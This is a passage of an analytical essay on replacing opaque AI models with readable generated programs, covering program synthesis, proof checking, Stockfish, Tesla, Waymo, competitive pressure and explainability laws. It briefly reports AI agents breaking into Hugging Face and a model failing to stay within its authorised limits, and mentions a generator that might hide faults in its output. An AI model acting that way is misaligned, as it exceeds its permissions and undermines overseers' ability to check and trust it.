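The second step has worked on a small scale. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained small networks on tasks such as checking whether brackets match. Their software grouped each network's internal states into a short list, found formulas for how each input moved the network from one state to another, and wrote the result as a Python program. This worked on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 for which GPT-4 failed to write correct code directly. Large language models are far more complicated,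 and their internal states don't fall into such neat groups.

The dilemma is about whether a readable program exists, but people also have to find it. Suppose a machine encrypts messages with a published cipher and a secret 128-bit key. A short, readable program could do the same, but writing it requires the key, and no known way of finding the key is much faster than trying the 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Similarly, a readable method for recognising faces might exist without anyone ever finding it. Training can find a network that recognises faces because a small change to the weights usually changes the results only a little, so the network can improve in small steps. A program is harder to improve this way because changing one character usually breaks it. Skalse accepts that a suitable program might be infeasibly hard to find, even with powerful AI.

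The dilemma also doesn't rule out both projects failing. Another reader argued that intelligence is "extremely detailed, messy, and highly heuristic", and that every example of it comes from brains or large networks, never from expert systems. On this view, people could understand an intelligent system only in outline. Skalse replied that a readable program could probably solve any problem for which people can explain their reasoning. He would also accept rules that only work well on average, such as starting a maze from the end, as long as people can understand them.

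That covers a good deal of medicine and law, but people are bad at explaining how they recognise a face or sense that a colleague is lying. Segerie and Gédéon point out that human knowledge is at least finite. Someone who learned a concept every minute for 20 years would know about ten million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as in Apple's macOS. Frontier models might write that much code, but nobody could hold it all in mind, and the concepts would affect one another, unlike the entries in a telephone directory.

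People may not need to understand a network fully to show that it is safe. David "davidad" Dalrymple suggests using a model checker, a program that tries to prove a property of an entire network. People would have to understand the property and trust the checker, but not understand how the network works. If this is feasible, Skalse's conclusion is less of a problem, because an unreadable network could still be provably safe in the respect that matters.

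A tiny network shows what makes this hard. Its two inputs, *a* and *b*, lie between 0 and 1, and it calculates

*u* = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*v* = max(0, *b* − *a*)

output = *u* + *v*

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. A quick check that bounds *u* and *v* separately finds that each can reach 1, so it guarantees only that the output is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because *u* and *v* can't both be above zero, and the checker can prove this by treating *a* ≥ *b* and *a* < *b* as separate cases. But each further unit can double the number of cases, so 100 units could produce more than 10³⁰. Better methods avoid most of these cases, but Dalrymple presents it as a hypothesis that such proofs are feasible for useful systems. Someone also has to state the property precisely, which is easy for a limit on an insulin dose and very hard for "does not manipulate people".

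Dalrymple is more hopeful about readable models of the world than about readable ways of acting in it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but the best play is well beyond what people understand. People could therefore insist on a readable model of a system such as a power grid, but accept an opaque controller if a checker can prove that it keeps the grid within safe limits.

### Work that requires learning on the job

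Most of the tasks measured so far are classifications, in which one input produces one label. Developers now also use frontier models for software engineering and research tasks that take hours or days. A model looking for a fault in unfamiliar software reads some of the code, guesses at a cause, runs a test and revises its guess. Nobody could have written what it learns along the way into a program beforehand.

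A readable program could contain a general method of learning instead. But even if the method is short, what it learns may not be. For a program that makes no random choices,

length of a description of its current state ≤ length of the program + length of everything it has taken in

plus a small constant. A learning program of 200 lines that has read ten gigabytes of logs could hold almost ten gigabytes of information that nobody can follow. Reviewers would know how it learns but not what it will conclude.

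Generators may tend to produce such programs when they have the choice. Kumar and colleagues also gave their task to general coding agents, including some built on frontier models, and asked them to write rules. The agents often wrote code to search for good rules and used whatever it found. Some tried to download existing learning software. The results here were still short rule sets, but on harder problems an agent might reasonably choose to build an artifact that keeps learning.

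Much of this work, however, already produces an artifact, so the work itself doesn't need to fit into one. When a frontier model writes a program, people can inspect the program before using it. The agents that spent 11 days proving Fermat's Last Theorem did a huge amount of opaque searching, but a small checker could still verify the result. Using models this way is design-time use, so it supports the proposal as long as the model is no longer involved once the program or proof is finished.

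Software work does not end with a readable artifact if the same model also keeps the software running, diagnoses failures and changes the live system. A fixed program can handle the failures its reviewers expected, but stopping an intruder who adapts to the defences may require a system that can adapt too. Some research has the same problem. An experiment can produce a result that others can repeat, but deciding which experiment is worth a year's budget depends on judgement that nobody knows how to write down.

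One reader of Skalse's post objected that only an artificial general intelligence could write a readable program with such abilities. Skalse agreed, but said he wanted to avoid having to trust that AI, not to avoid building it. In the meantime, artifacts will probably cover routine decisions first and long, adaptive work last, and much of the catastrophic risk may come from the adaptive work.

### Readable programs with opaque parts

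Skalse expects that competitive systems will need some opaque components in at least some fields. A hybrid system places these components inside a readable structure. For example, a chess program can use readable code to search through moves and a neural network to judge the resulting positions, as Stockfish has since 2020. One reader suggested having language models write a thousand functions that describe a position, which might allow a smaller network to judge it.

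The readable part of a hybrid is only as reliable as the information it receives. Suppose a rule identifies a flower when separate networks detect petals, a disk and a stem. If each network detects its feature in 90% of flowers, independently of the others, the rule recognises

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of them. A reader can confirm that the rule is sensible without learning which flowers it will miss, because the reasons lie inside the networks.

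Opacity can also return in a less obvious place. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last step of tabular foundation models so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes:

prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

For a loan, *y*₁ might be 1 if the first past borrower defaulted and 0 if not. If three borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two defaulted, the predicted risk is 0.8. A loan officer could look up all three. On 55 datasets, making the models transparent in this way barely changed their performance. But the opaque network still sets the weights. If it treated two borrowers as similar because of where they live, the loan officer could not tell from the average.

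*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaced attention heads in already trained language models with code. An attention head determines how much a model draws on each earlier word when it processes the next. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Python programs to imitate the heads, and in one model, many of the programs that matched best simply put most of the weight on the first word. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average.

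A language model with a quarter of its attention patterns replaced by Python programs is still a black box, because the rest of the network is unchanged. In one of the models, switching the same heads off did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, so many of those heads were probably doing little. Hayes and colleagues found that the programs had a clearer advantage over switching heads off once they replaced heads that mattered more.

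Hybrids are most useful for safety when the readable part can override the opaque part, as when a program's last line removes any drug the patient is allergic to. Similarly, if an opaque model recommended insulin doses, one line of code could cap them at a limit set by doctors.

A readable rule works when it limits something that instruments can measure directly, such as a dose, a speed or a sum of money. A car's software can also contain the line "never drive towards a pedestrian", but it needs a neural network to find the pedestrians. Similarly, a rule against sending threats or helping with a cyberattack would need an opaque model to judge what counts as one. Readable rules against the harms that people most fear from frontier models would often depend on this kind of judgement.

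## Competitive pressure to deploy the black box

Even where a readable program can do a job, a company may deploy a black box because it does the job slightly better, or because the company fears a rival will deploy one. The adoption premise holds only if companies resist this pressure or if the readable program is also the better business choice.

### Gwern's two arguments

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AI will lose to AI that acts for itself. His first argument is about people's time. If people take up a share *h* of the time a process needs, then even an infinitely fast computer can't speed up the whole process by more than

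1/*h*

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can run. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer causes half of the delay. Improving the software can never make that system more than twice as fast.

Human involvement can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", each player uses a chess program. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. He adds that customers mostly want results, so they would rather reach a destination than get good directions to it.

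His second argument is that freedom to act makes a system better at learning. Suppose a battery fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within about a degree. If it learns from measurements taken at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand of them. If it chooses each measurement itself, it can test 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, halving the remaining range each time. Ten measurements are then enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

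One of Gwern's examples is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict moves in a collection of human games but became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions outside that collection. Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose to just answer, so it can match any tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

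Much of the first argument does not apply to readable artifacts, because they can act without a person, as Google's scheduling rule does. People cause delays only when the program is changed. If the generator takes one day to revise an artifact and reviewers take nine days to check it, an instant generator would shorten the cycle only from ten days to nine. A rival that installs a retrained network every day could respond nine times as often. That difference matters a great deal in fraud detection, where criminals adapt, but very little for a formula that stays in use for years.

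The second argument also applies only in part. The method for testing the battery takes a few lines of code, so a program can choose its own data and still be readable. The generator can also run its experiments at design time, as AlphaEvolve does. But a fixed artifact can't learn after release. Gwern warns that systems trained on experts' records can fail badly outside routine use, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no examples of them. An artifact based on such records would have the same gap until somebody revised it.

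Gwern also remarks that it would be "hopeless" to expect everyone to use simple, predictable linear models instead of neural networks. His claim is that people will choose whatever performs best, which doesn't depend on agency. This is a stronger objection to deploying artifacts than either of his main arguments, because artifacts are less accurate than frontier models on many tasks.

### A game between two firms

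Suppose two companies sell fraud detection to banks, and each has to choose between a readable artifact and a black box. The table shows hypothetical annual profits in millions of dollars, with company A's profit first.

| | B deploys a readable artifact | B deploys a black box |
|---|---|---|
| **A deploys a readable artifact** | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| **A deploys a black box** | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

If only one of two competing companies deploys a black box, it takes customers from the other. If both deploy one, neither gains customers, but both pay for more computing power and for failures they can't explain.

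The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Company A is better off by 2 with a black box than with the artifact, whatever B deploys. If B deploys the artifact, A earns 7 instead of 5. If B deploys a black box, A earns 1 instead of losing 1. The same is true for B, so both companies deploy black boxes and earn 1 each, although they would earn 5 each if both deployed the artifact.

Now suppose the law makes each company pay an amount *L* for using a black box. Company A prefers the artifact if

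7 − *L* < 5 and 1 − *L* < −1

and both are true when *L* is more than 2. Above that level, the artifact is the better choice whatever the other company does. A saving of more than 2 from running the artifact would have the same effect.

However, liability deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a black box has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. If A had to pay for all of it, the expected cost would be $5 million a year, more than enough to change A's decision. But if A is worth only $500 million, its expected cost falls to $500,000 a year, and it would deploy the black box. This problem remains unless the law also makes companies insure themselves for the full damage.

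Artifacts cause harm too, so liability affects the choice between deploying an artifact and a frontier model only if it differs between them. If victims have to prove that a company was careless, readable code could even put the company at a disadvantage, because the victims' lawyers could point to the faulty line.

The game also leaves out the future. Suppose the companies meet every year, and each uses an artifact until the other switches to a black box, then uses a black box forever. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar of profit a year from now. Staying with the artifact pays if

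5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 7 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 1/3. Most companies value next year's profits far more highly than that, so two rivals might cooperate without any law. But each has to see what the other has deployed, and a company that expects to win the whole market this year has no reason to care about later rounds. Cooperation also gets harder with more companies, because any one of them can end it.

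The table includes neither harm to the public nor customers who would pay more for a system they can inspect. The largest assumption is that the black box performs better, which is not true of every task.

### Stockfish

Chess offers a clear test of what happens when it does. Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers. It searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation to score the positions they lead to. For years the evaluation was code that the developers wrote by hand, based on experts' chess concepts, and tuned by running large numbers of test games.

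Stockfish was still improving quickly with this readable evaluation when version 11 came out in January 2020. The Stockfish team rated version 11 50 Elo points above the previous version and 150 above the one that had lost to DeepMind's AlphaZero two years earlier.

On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could score positions in place of the hand-written evaluation. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test between the two versions. The network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, it took 63% of the points, a lead of about 93 Elo. In a second test, with more thinking time and more processor threads, the lead was 89 Elo.

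Stockfish 12 followed in September with the network switched on by default. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the total gain over Stockfish 11 at about 130 points. The Stockfish team pointed out that the network ran well on ordinary processors, so users didn't need new hardware to benefit.

The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for almost three more years, hoping to get ideas from it for improving the network or the search. They didn't get any, and they deleted it in July 2023 (*Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele*, 2023). In their explanation, which appears in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called the old code "probably the best of its class". It made up about a quarter of the program, but deleting it lowered the program's rating by only about 2 Elo points.

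The program had still been using the old hand-written evaluation when one side had far more material, because speed mattered more than accuracy in those nearly decided positions. The Stockfish wiki, as quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, rates the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points below the network by the time it was removed. That gap implies that a program with the network would score about 81% against one without it.

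Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without the hand-written evaluation. The Stockfish team had kept this readable code only to judge nearly decided positions quickly, and they replaced it with a second, smaller network. By 2026 the main network had improved enough for the team to drop the small one too. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 rating points stronger than the version before it.

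The volunteers had no profit motive, but they had a single measure of success, playing strength, and could detect a difference of 2 points by running 100,000 games. The worst a bad evaluation could do was lose a game, so nobody had a strong reason to give up playing strength for readability. Experts wrote the old evaluation. A frontier model might write a better one today, but Poesia and Sampaio's chess experiment gives little reason to expect it to match the network.

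### Tesla's driving software

Tesla made a similar change in a product that can kill people. Version 11 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, including explicit instructions for roundabouts. InsideEVs describes a demonstration in which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said version 12 had "basically none of that".

Tesla customers began receiving version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in early 2024. According to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, one neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced the code for driving on city streets. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla replaced the remaining hand-written driving commands at the end of September 2024.

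Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, acknowledged that the older, modular approach the company gave up was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But he said that turning human values into code had proved very hard. Teslarati gives his example of a car deciding whether to drive around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. A programmer would have to specify how deep a puddle justifies this and how far ahead the lane must be clear, then do the same for thousands of other situations. A network can learn such judgements from recordings of people driving.

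Elluswamy's other reason was that a single network, trained as a whole from camera input to steering, can learn which details matter for driving. In a modular system, programmers decide what information the vision software passes to the steering software.

Training on human drivers also teaches a network their bad habits. During Musk's demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop completely at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. A programmer writing code by hand can require a full stop, and a reviewer can confirm the rule, but developers training a network on video have to find enough examples of the rare drivers who stop completely.

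The evidence that the network drives better is much weaker than the evidence from chess. Fortune examined Musk's praise for a later version and found that the comparison mixed recordings from before and after Tesla replaced the highway code. When observers left out the older recordings, the improvement on highways was more gradual. The network may have caused that improvement, but there could be other explanations. On city streets, one tracking site's data showed the distance between critical interventions rising from 21 miles to 40. All the versions compared already used a network in cities, so the increase doesn't measure how much Tesla gained by dropping its code. Even at 40 miles between critical interventions, the system still depended heavily on a driver who was ready to take over.

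### Where readable code kept its place

The robotaxi company Waymo has moved more cautiously. Waymo (2026) argued in an August post that "you can't build trust with a black box". Its cars use neural networks to drive, but a separate onboard system checks every path the networks propose. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes a Waymo executive as saying that systems that use a single network to turn sensor data into steering can't meet the company's safety standard at its scale.

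Waymo's cars have no driver to correct a mistake, which probably gives the company a stronger reason to pay for extra checks than Tesla had in 2024. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) claims more than 100 million fully autonomous miles and over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. These figures are Waymo's own, and Axios notes that strict safety standards would favour Waymo because of its long head start. The figures suggest that an extra layer of checks can survive in a competitive market, but they don't show that readable code can, because Waymo's checking system is also based on AI.

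Google's scheduling rule is better evidence for readable code. Gwern quotes a talk by Jeff Dean, then at Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory, who recommended machine learning "anywhere we're using heuristics to make a decision". Dean's list included choosing which jobs should share a machine, a task for which Google later installed a readable rule. The company used machine learning to write the rule rather than to replace it. Because the readable rule also performed better, Google faced no dilemma like the one in the game.

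Stockfish still uses readable code for its search, which follows exact rules, whereas judging a position means weighing many small features that experts can't fully describe. The same division appears in Elluswamy's puddle example. Readable code seems to last only where people can state the method exactly, without relying on judgement they can't put into words.

### Running costs and debugging

Artifacts are cheap to run. Suppose a bank makes ten million decisions a day using a frontier model, at a tenth of a cent each. It would pay $10,000 a day for answers that a short program could give on a single computer for almost nothing. The program would also answer in microseconds, while a large model might need a second or more.

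However, companies can save much of this money without making their systems readable, by training a small network to imitate a large one. Waymo does this to save computing power in its cars, and Stockfish's second network, a small black box, was fast enough to replace simple code. High costs are therefore a reason to stop calling a frontier model for every decision, but the replacement may be just as opaque.

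Transparent artifacts are easier to debug, an advantage that is harder to get any other way and matters most when a fault stops the whole business. Engineers at Google, for example, could trace a bad scheduling decision to one of four terms in a formula. Tesla's example shows that a company may still give up this advantage if it expects large enough gains in performance.

### Fast decisions and strategic ones

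Gwern expects competition to push people out of one decision after another. Drexler thinks this will happen mainly with fast, tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. In these cases, an army or a bank that waits for a person may lose to one that doesn't. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and have higher stakes and less clear criteria. Drexler argues that an AI system capable of making excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can benefit from its abilities and still choose for themselves.

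Drexler answers the objection that strategy sometimes requires speed by pointing to American nuclear strategy. Officials have revised it over decades, but it provides for an immediate response to an attack. People can deliberate over a plan in advance and let it operate quickly. If a crisis left only minutes, a leader could still pick from a short list of options. He concludes that handing AI increasingly high-level decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, and that senior people will want to keep their authority anyway.

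A readable artifact is a plan of this kind. People can take weeks to approve a rule for disconnecting parts of a power grid, and a computer can then apply it within milliseconds. So, despite Drexler's concession about tactical decisions, black boxes have a speed advantage only where people can't write a good enough rule.

Gwern's argument gives little support to the case for using artifacts in strategic decisions. A government that asks a frontier model for five economic plans and chooses one keeps its authority but still depends on an opaque adviser. Gwern would also doubt that the choice stays meaningful. He argues that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and he sees signs of this among the American pilots who oversee military drones.

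Advanced chess supports Gwern's view, but chess players find out quickly and beyond dispute when they were wrong to overrule the program. Nobody can easily show that the economic plan a minister chose was worse than the one the model ranked highest. This gives leaders an excuse to keep making the decisions, but it also makes it hard to tell whether they still exercise their own judgement.

### Voluntary restraint in 2026

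In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which is some evidence that leading AI developers may not accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the reasoning in the bottom-right corner of the game, where a company expects to lose if it holds back alone.

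Six months later, companies did pause on their own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

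OpenAI went further in September, when it paused most work with its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Giving up a flagship release is a commercial sacrifice that a simple reading of the game would not predict. But OpenAI had just had several public security failures and faced investigations over them. These had raised *L* in the game, so releasing a model that OpenAI knew to be unreliable could have harmed it more than waiting.

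Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to mutual restraint in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this commitment. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models.

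The repeated game requires each company to have a way to find out whether the others are keeping their promises, and embedded evaluators could provide it. The evaluators would have to be free to report what they see, and competitors would need to respond when a company broke a promise.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no Chinese developer signed it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026), but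 the appointment alone does not make the accord binding.

Companies kept competing throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, initially with restricted access, the day after the accord. Neither launch broke a commitment, since no company had agreed to stop releasing models. The commitments cover how quickly companies develop frontier models and who monitors that development. They don't require companies to replace any model with a readable program.

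## Laws that require explainable decisions as a precedent

If a black box is more profitable, a company may need a legal reason to deploy a readable program instead. Some laws have required organisations to explain their decisions since the 1970s, so there is some evidence of how organisations respond to such requirements.

These laws impose three different duties. A duty to give reasons requires an organisation to tell people why a decision went against them. A duty to disclose requires it to describe how its system works in general. A duty to use an understandable system is the only one that directly excludes black boxes, which are systems that people can't follow or check.

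### Refused credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders that refuse someone credit must give specific reasons, at least if the applicant asks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes the Act's rules, known as Regulation B. Its official interpretation of them requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor counted against the applicant.

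A black box can meet that standard. Suppose a neural network refuses applicants only if they have both a new job and a new address. One common way to explain such a model, called Shapley values, is to add the facts one at a time in every possible order and average how much each one changes the result. If the job comes first, it changes nothing, and the address then triggers the refusal. In the other order, the job triggers it. Each fact therefore gets

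(0 + 1)/2 = 1/2

of the blame. The lender can put "length of employment" and "length of residence" in its letter, and both are accurate. The applicant doesn't learn that changing either fact would have been enough, and nobody at the lender has had to understand the network.

The bureau later took a stricter line, confirming in CFPB (2022) that lenders owed applicants specific reasons even when they used complex algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) concluded that a lender may break the law just by using a model too complex to yield reasons. On that reading, the duty to give reasons becomes a duty to use an understandable system. A second circular, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one.

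The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, because it wanted less guidance and less enforcement. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and does not dispute either circular's legal conclusions.

The duty to give reasons remains. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the bureau made three main changes to the regulation from 21 July 2026, and none of them concerns that duty. One change removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. This gives lenders one fewer reason to study what their models do.

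### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice has read this largely as a duty to give reasons rather than to disclose how a system works.

The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that such a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how much her data would have had to differ to change the result. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it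 must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

A company can produce that kind of explanation without understanding its model, for example by raising the customer's income in the input a little at a time until the network accepts her. A readable model isn't enough on its own, because the court held that handing over the algorithm does not count as an intelligible explanation. The words "actually applied" do give companies some reason to avoid black boxes. Mondaq reports that the explanation has to cover any discrepancy between the real profile and the one the customer was told about, so it is risky for a company to explain its network with a simpler model that only imitates it.

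The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Detailed instructions might satisfy this duty to disclose. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) creates a duty to give reasons by letting people ask what part the AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them. That right excludes critical infrastructure, such as traffic control and electricity supply. The exclusion makes sense for a right about individual decisions, but it leaves out the systems that could do the most damage.

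The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list the right to an explanation among the postponed provisions, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how anyone could use the right before then.

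The duties don't apply to a high-risk system already in use when they begin unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installs a black box in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years. The EU regulation already distinguishes expert systems from machine learning in its categories for the bodies that will assess high-risk AI, but it offers no reward for choosing expert systems, which are readable.

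### Rules against systems that people can't follow or check

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public bodies make individual decisions entirely by algorithm. It upheld the law on condition that the body in charge masters the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled a person's case. An algorithm that can revise its own rules can't be the sole basis for a decision unless the public body controls and validates the revisions.

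This would prevent a public body from installing a generator's nightly changes without review. But a neural network that stops learning before deployment doesn't revise its own rules, so the only obstacle to using it would be the duty to explain it in detail. The ruling also doesn't apply if an official makes the final decision, however quickly. And officials could have explained Robodebt's averaging in one sentence, so the ruling would have done little to prevent that kind of harm.

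In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further, holding that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special technical knowledge. About two million people had voted in the 2005 federal election on machines that recorded votes only electronically. The court held that official tests of sample machines could not replace checks by citizens. It let the election result stand because it had no evidence of errors.

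A paper record of each vote could have satisfied the court because anyone can count paper, but readable software would not have, since most voters can't read code. The ruling therefore requires independent checking more than transparency. Germany went back to paper ballots, but companies using frontier models often have no cheap and familiar alternative.

Aircraft software is the closest match to the artifact proposal. American and European aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that software is fit to fly, and the standard gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. At the highest level, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and all code back to a requirement. They must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome on its own.

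Suppose an aircraft deploys its speed brakes if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. There are eight combinations of these conditions, but four tests are enough:

| Armed | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Brakes deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in arming, the bottom two only in the right wheels, and the first and third only in the left wheels. A neural network has few explicit decisions to test this way, and usually no line of code that matches a requirement. The standard makes neural networks very hard to certify for the most critical jobs, though it doesn't ban them.

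DO-178C also covers tools that write code. Developers have to show that such a tool is reliable only if they check its code less thoroughly than they would check a person's. The case for transparent artifacts likewise relies on checking the output instead of establishing that the generator is reliable, but the standard was written for tools with accidental faults, not for a generator that might hide faults in its output.

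Certification, like a proof, can't correct a bad specification. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down because of false readings from a single sensor. The code met its specification, but Boeing had relied on one sensor and misjudged how pilots would respond.

| Law or ruling | Main duty | Status in October 2026 | Can a black box comply? |
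|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Give reasons | In force, without the circulars on algorithms | Yes, with accurate reasons |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | Give reasons | In force | Yes, if the explanation matches the real procedure |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Give reasons | On paper since August 2026 | Probably |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Disclose how the system works | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably |
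| French ruling of 2018 | Use an understandable system | In force | Only if officials can explain it in detail |
| German ruling of 2009 | Use a system that citizens can check | In force | Only with a separate check, such as paper records |
| DO-178C | Use traceable, tested code | In use | With great difficulty at the highest level |

### How lenders responded

It is hard to tell what the American duty to give reasons changed, because lenders have worked under it for half a century and there is no similar market without it. For most of that time they relied on scorecards, which add up points for facts such as income and payment history. Scorecards make it easy to give reasons, but lenders would probably have used them anyway, since for decades few methods predicted better.

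The period after machine learning offered an alternative is more informative. In a 2022 circular, the bureau acknowledged that some lenders were using black boxes and explaining the results afterwards, and warned that such explanations are only approximations. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO helped run a contest in which teams were supposed to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, most British financial firms that used AI also used some method of explaining it, and nearly half only partly understood the AI they used.

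This evidence doesn't show how many lenders would have chosen a readable model under a stricter law, and the British survey covered much more than lending. But the evidence suggests that a duty to give reasons mainly creates demand for explanations, which companies can add to a black-box model. The rules for aircraft and German elections had more effect on the systems themselves because an explanation after the fact would not have satisfied those rules.

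### What it costs to build a model for regulators

*Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) measured how much accuracy a language model loses if it has to base its decisions on approved concepts. The model used a global insurance company's descriptions of car accidents to decide whether the insured driver was liable, not liable or partly liable. It was built on BERT, a small and fairly old language model that classifies text instead of writing it.

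An expert chose eight concepts, such as "the other driver took no defensive action", and workers marked them in 2,000 statements. The model compares each sentence of a new statement with the average example of each concept, and keeps the best match as that concept's similarity, *s*. The score for each verdict is then in effect a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₈*s*₈

The expert set the sign of every weight, and training can change a weight's size but not its sign. Evidence that the insured driver was at fault can therefore only raise the score for "liable".

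Kenny and Shah also tested the method on beer reviews, and accuracy fell by an average of 7.34 percentage points across the two tasks. Their other results help to explain the loss:

| Model | Accidents | Beer reviews | Right concept ranked first (accidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 68.7% | 84.2% | – |
| Each sentence read alone, model finds its own concepts | 63.3% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
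| Each sentence read alone, approved concepts | 60.8% | 77.4% | 45.9% |
| Sentences read in context, model finds its own concepts | 69.0% | 83.7% | 12.3% |
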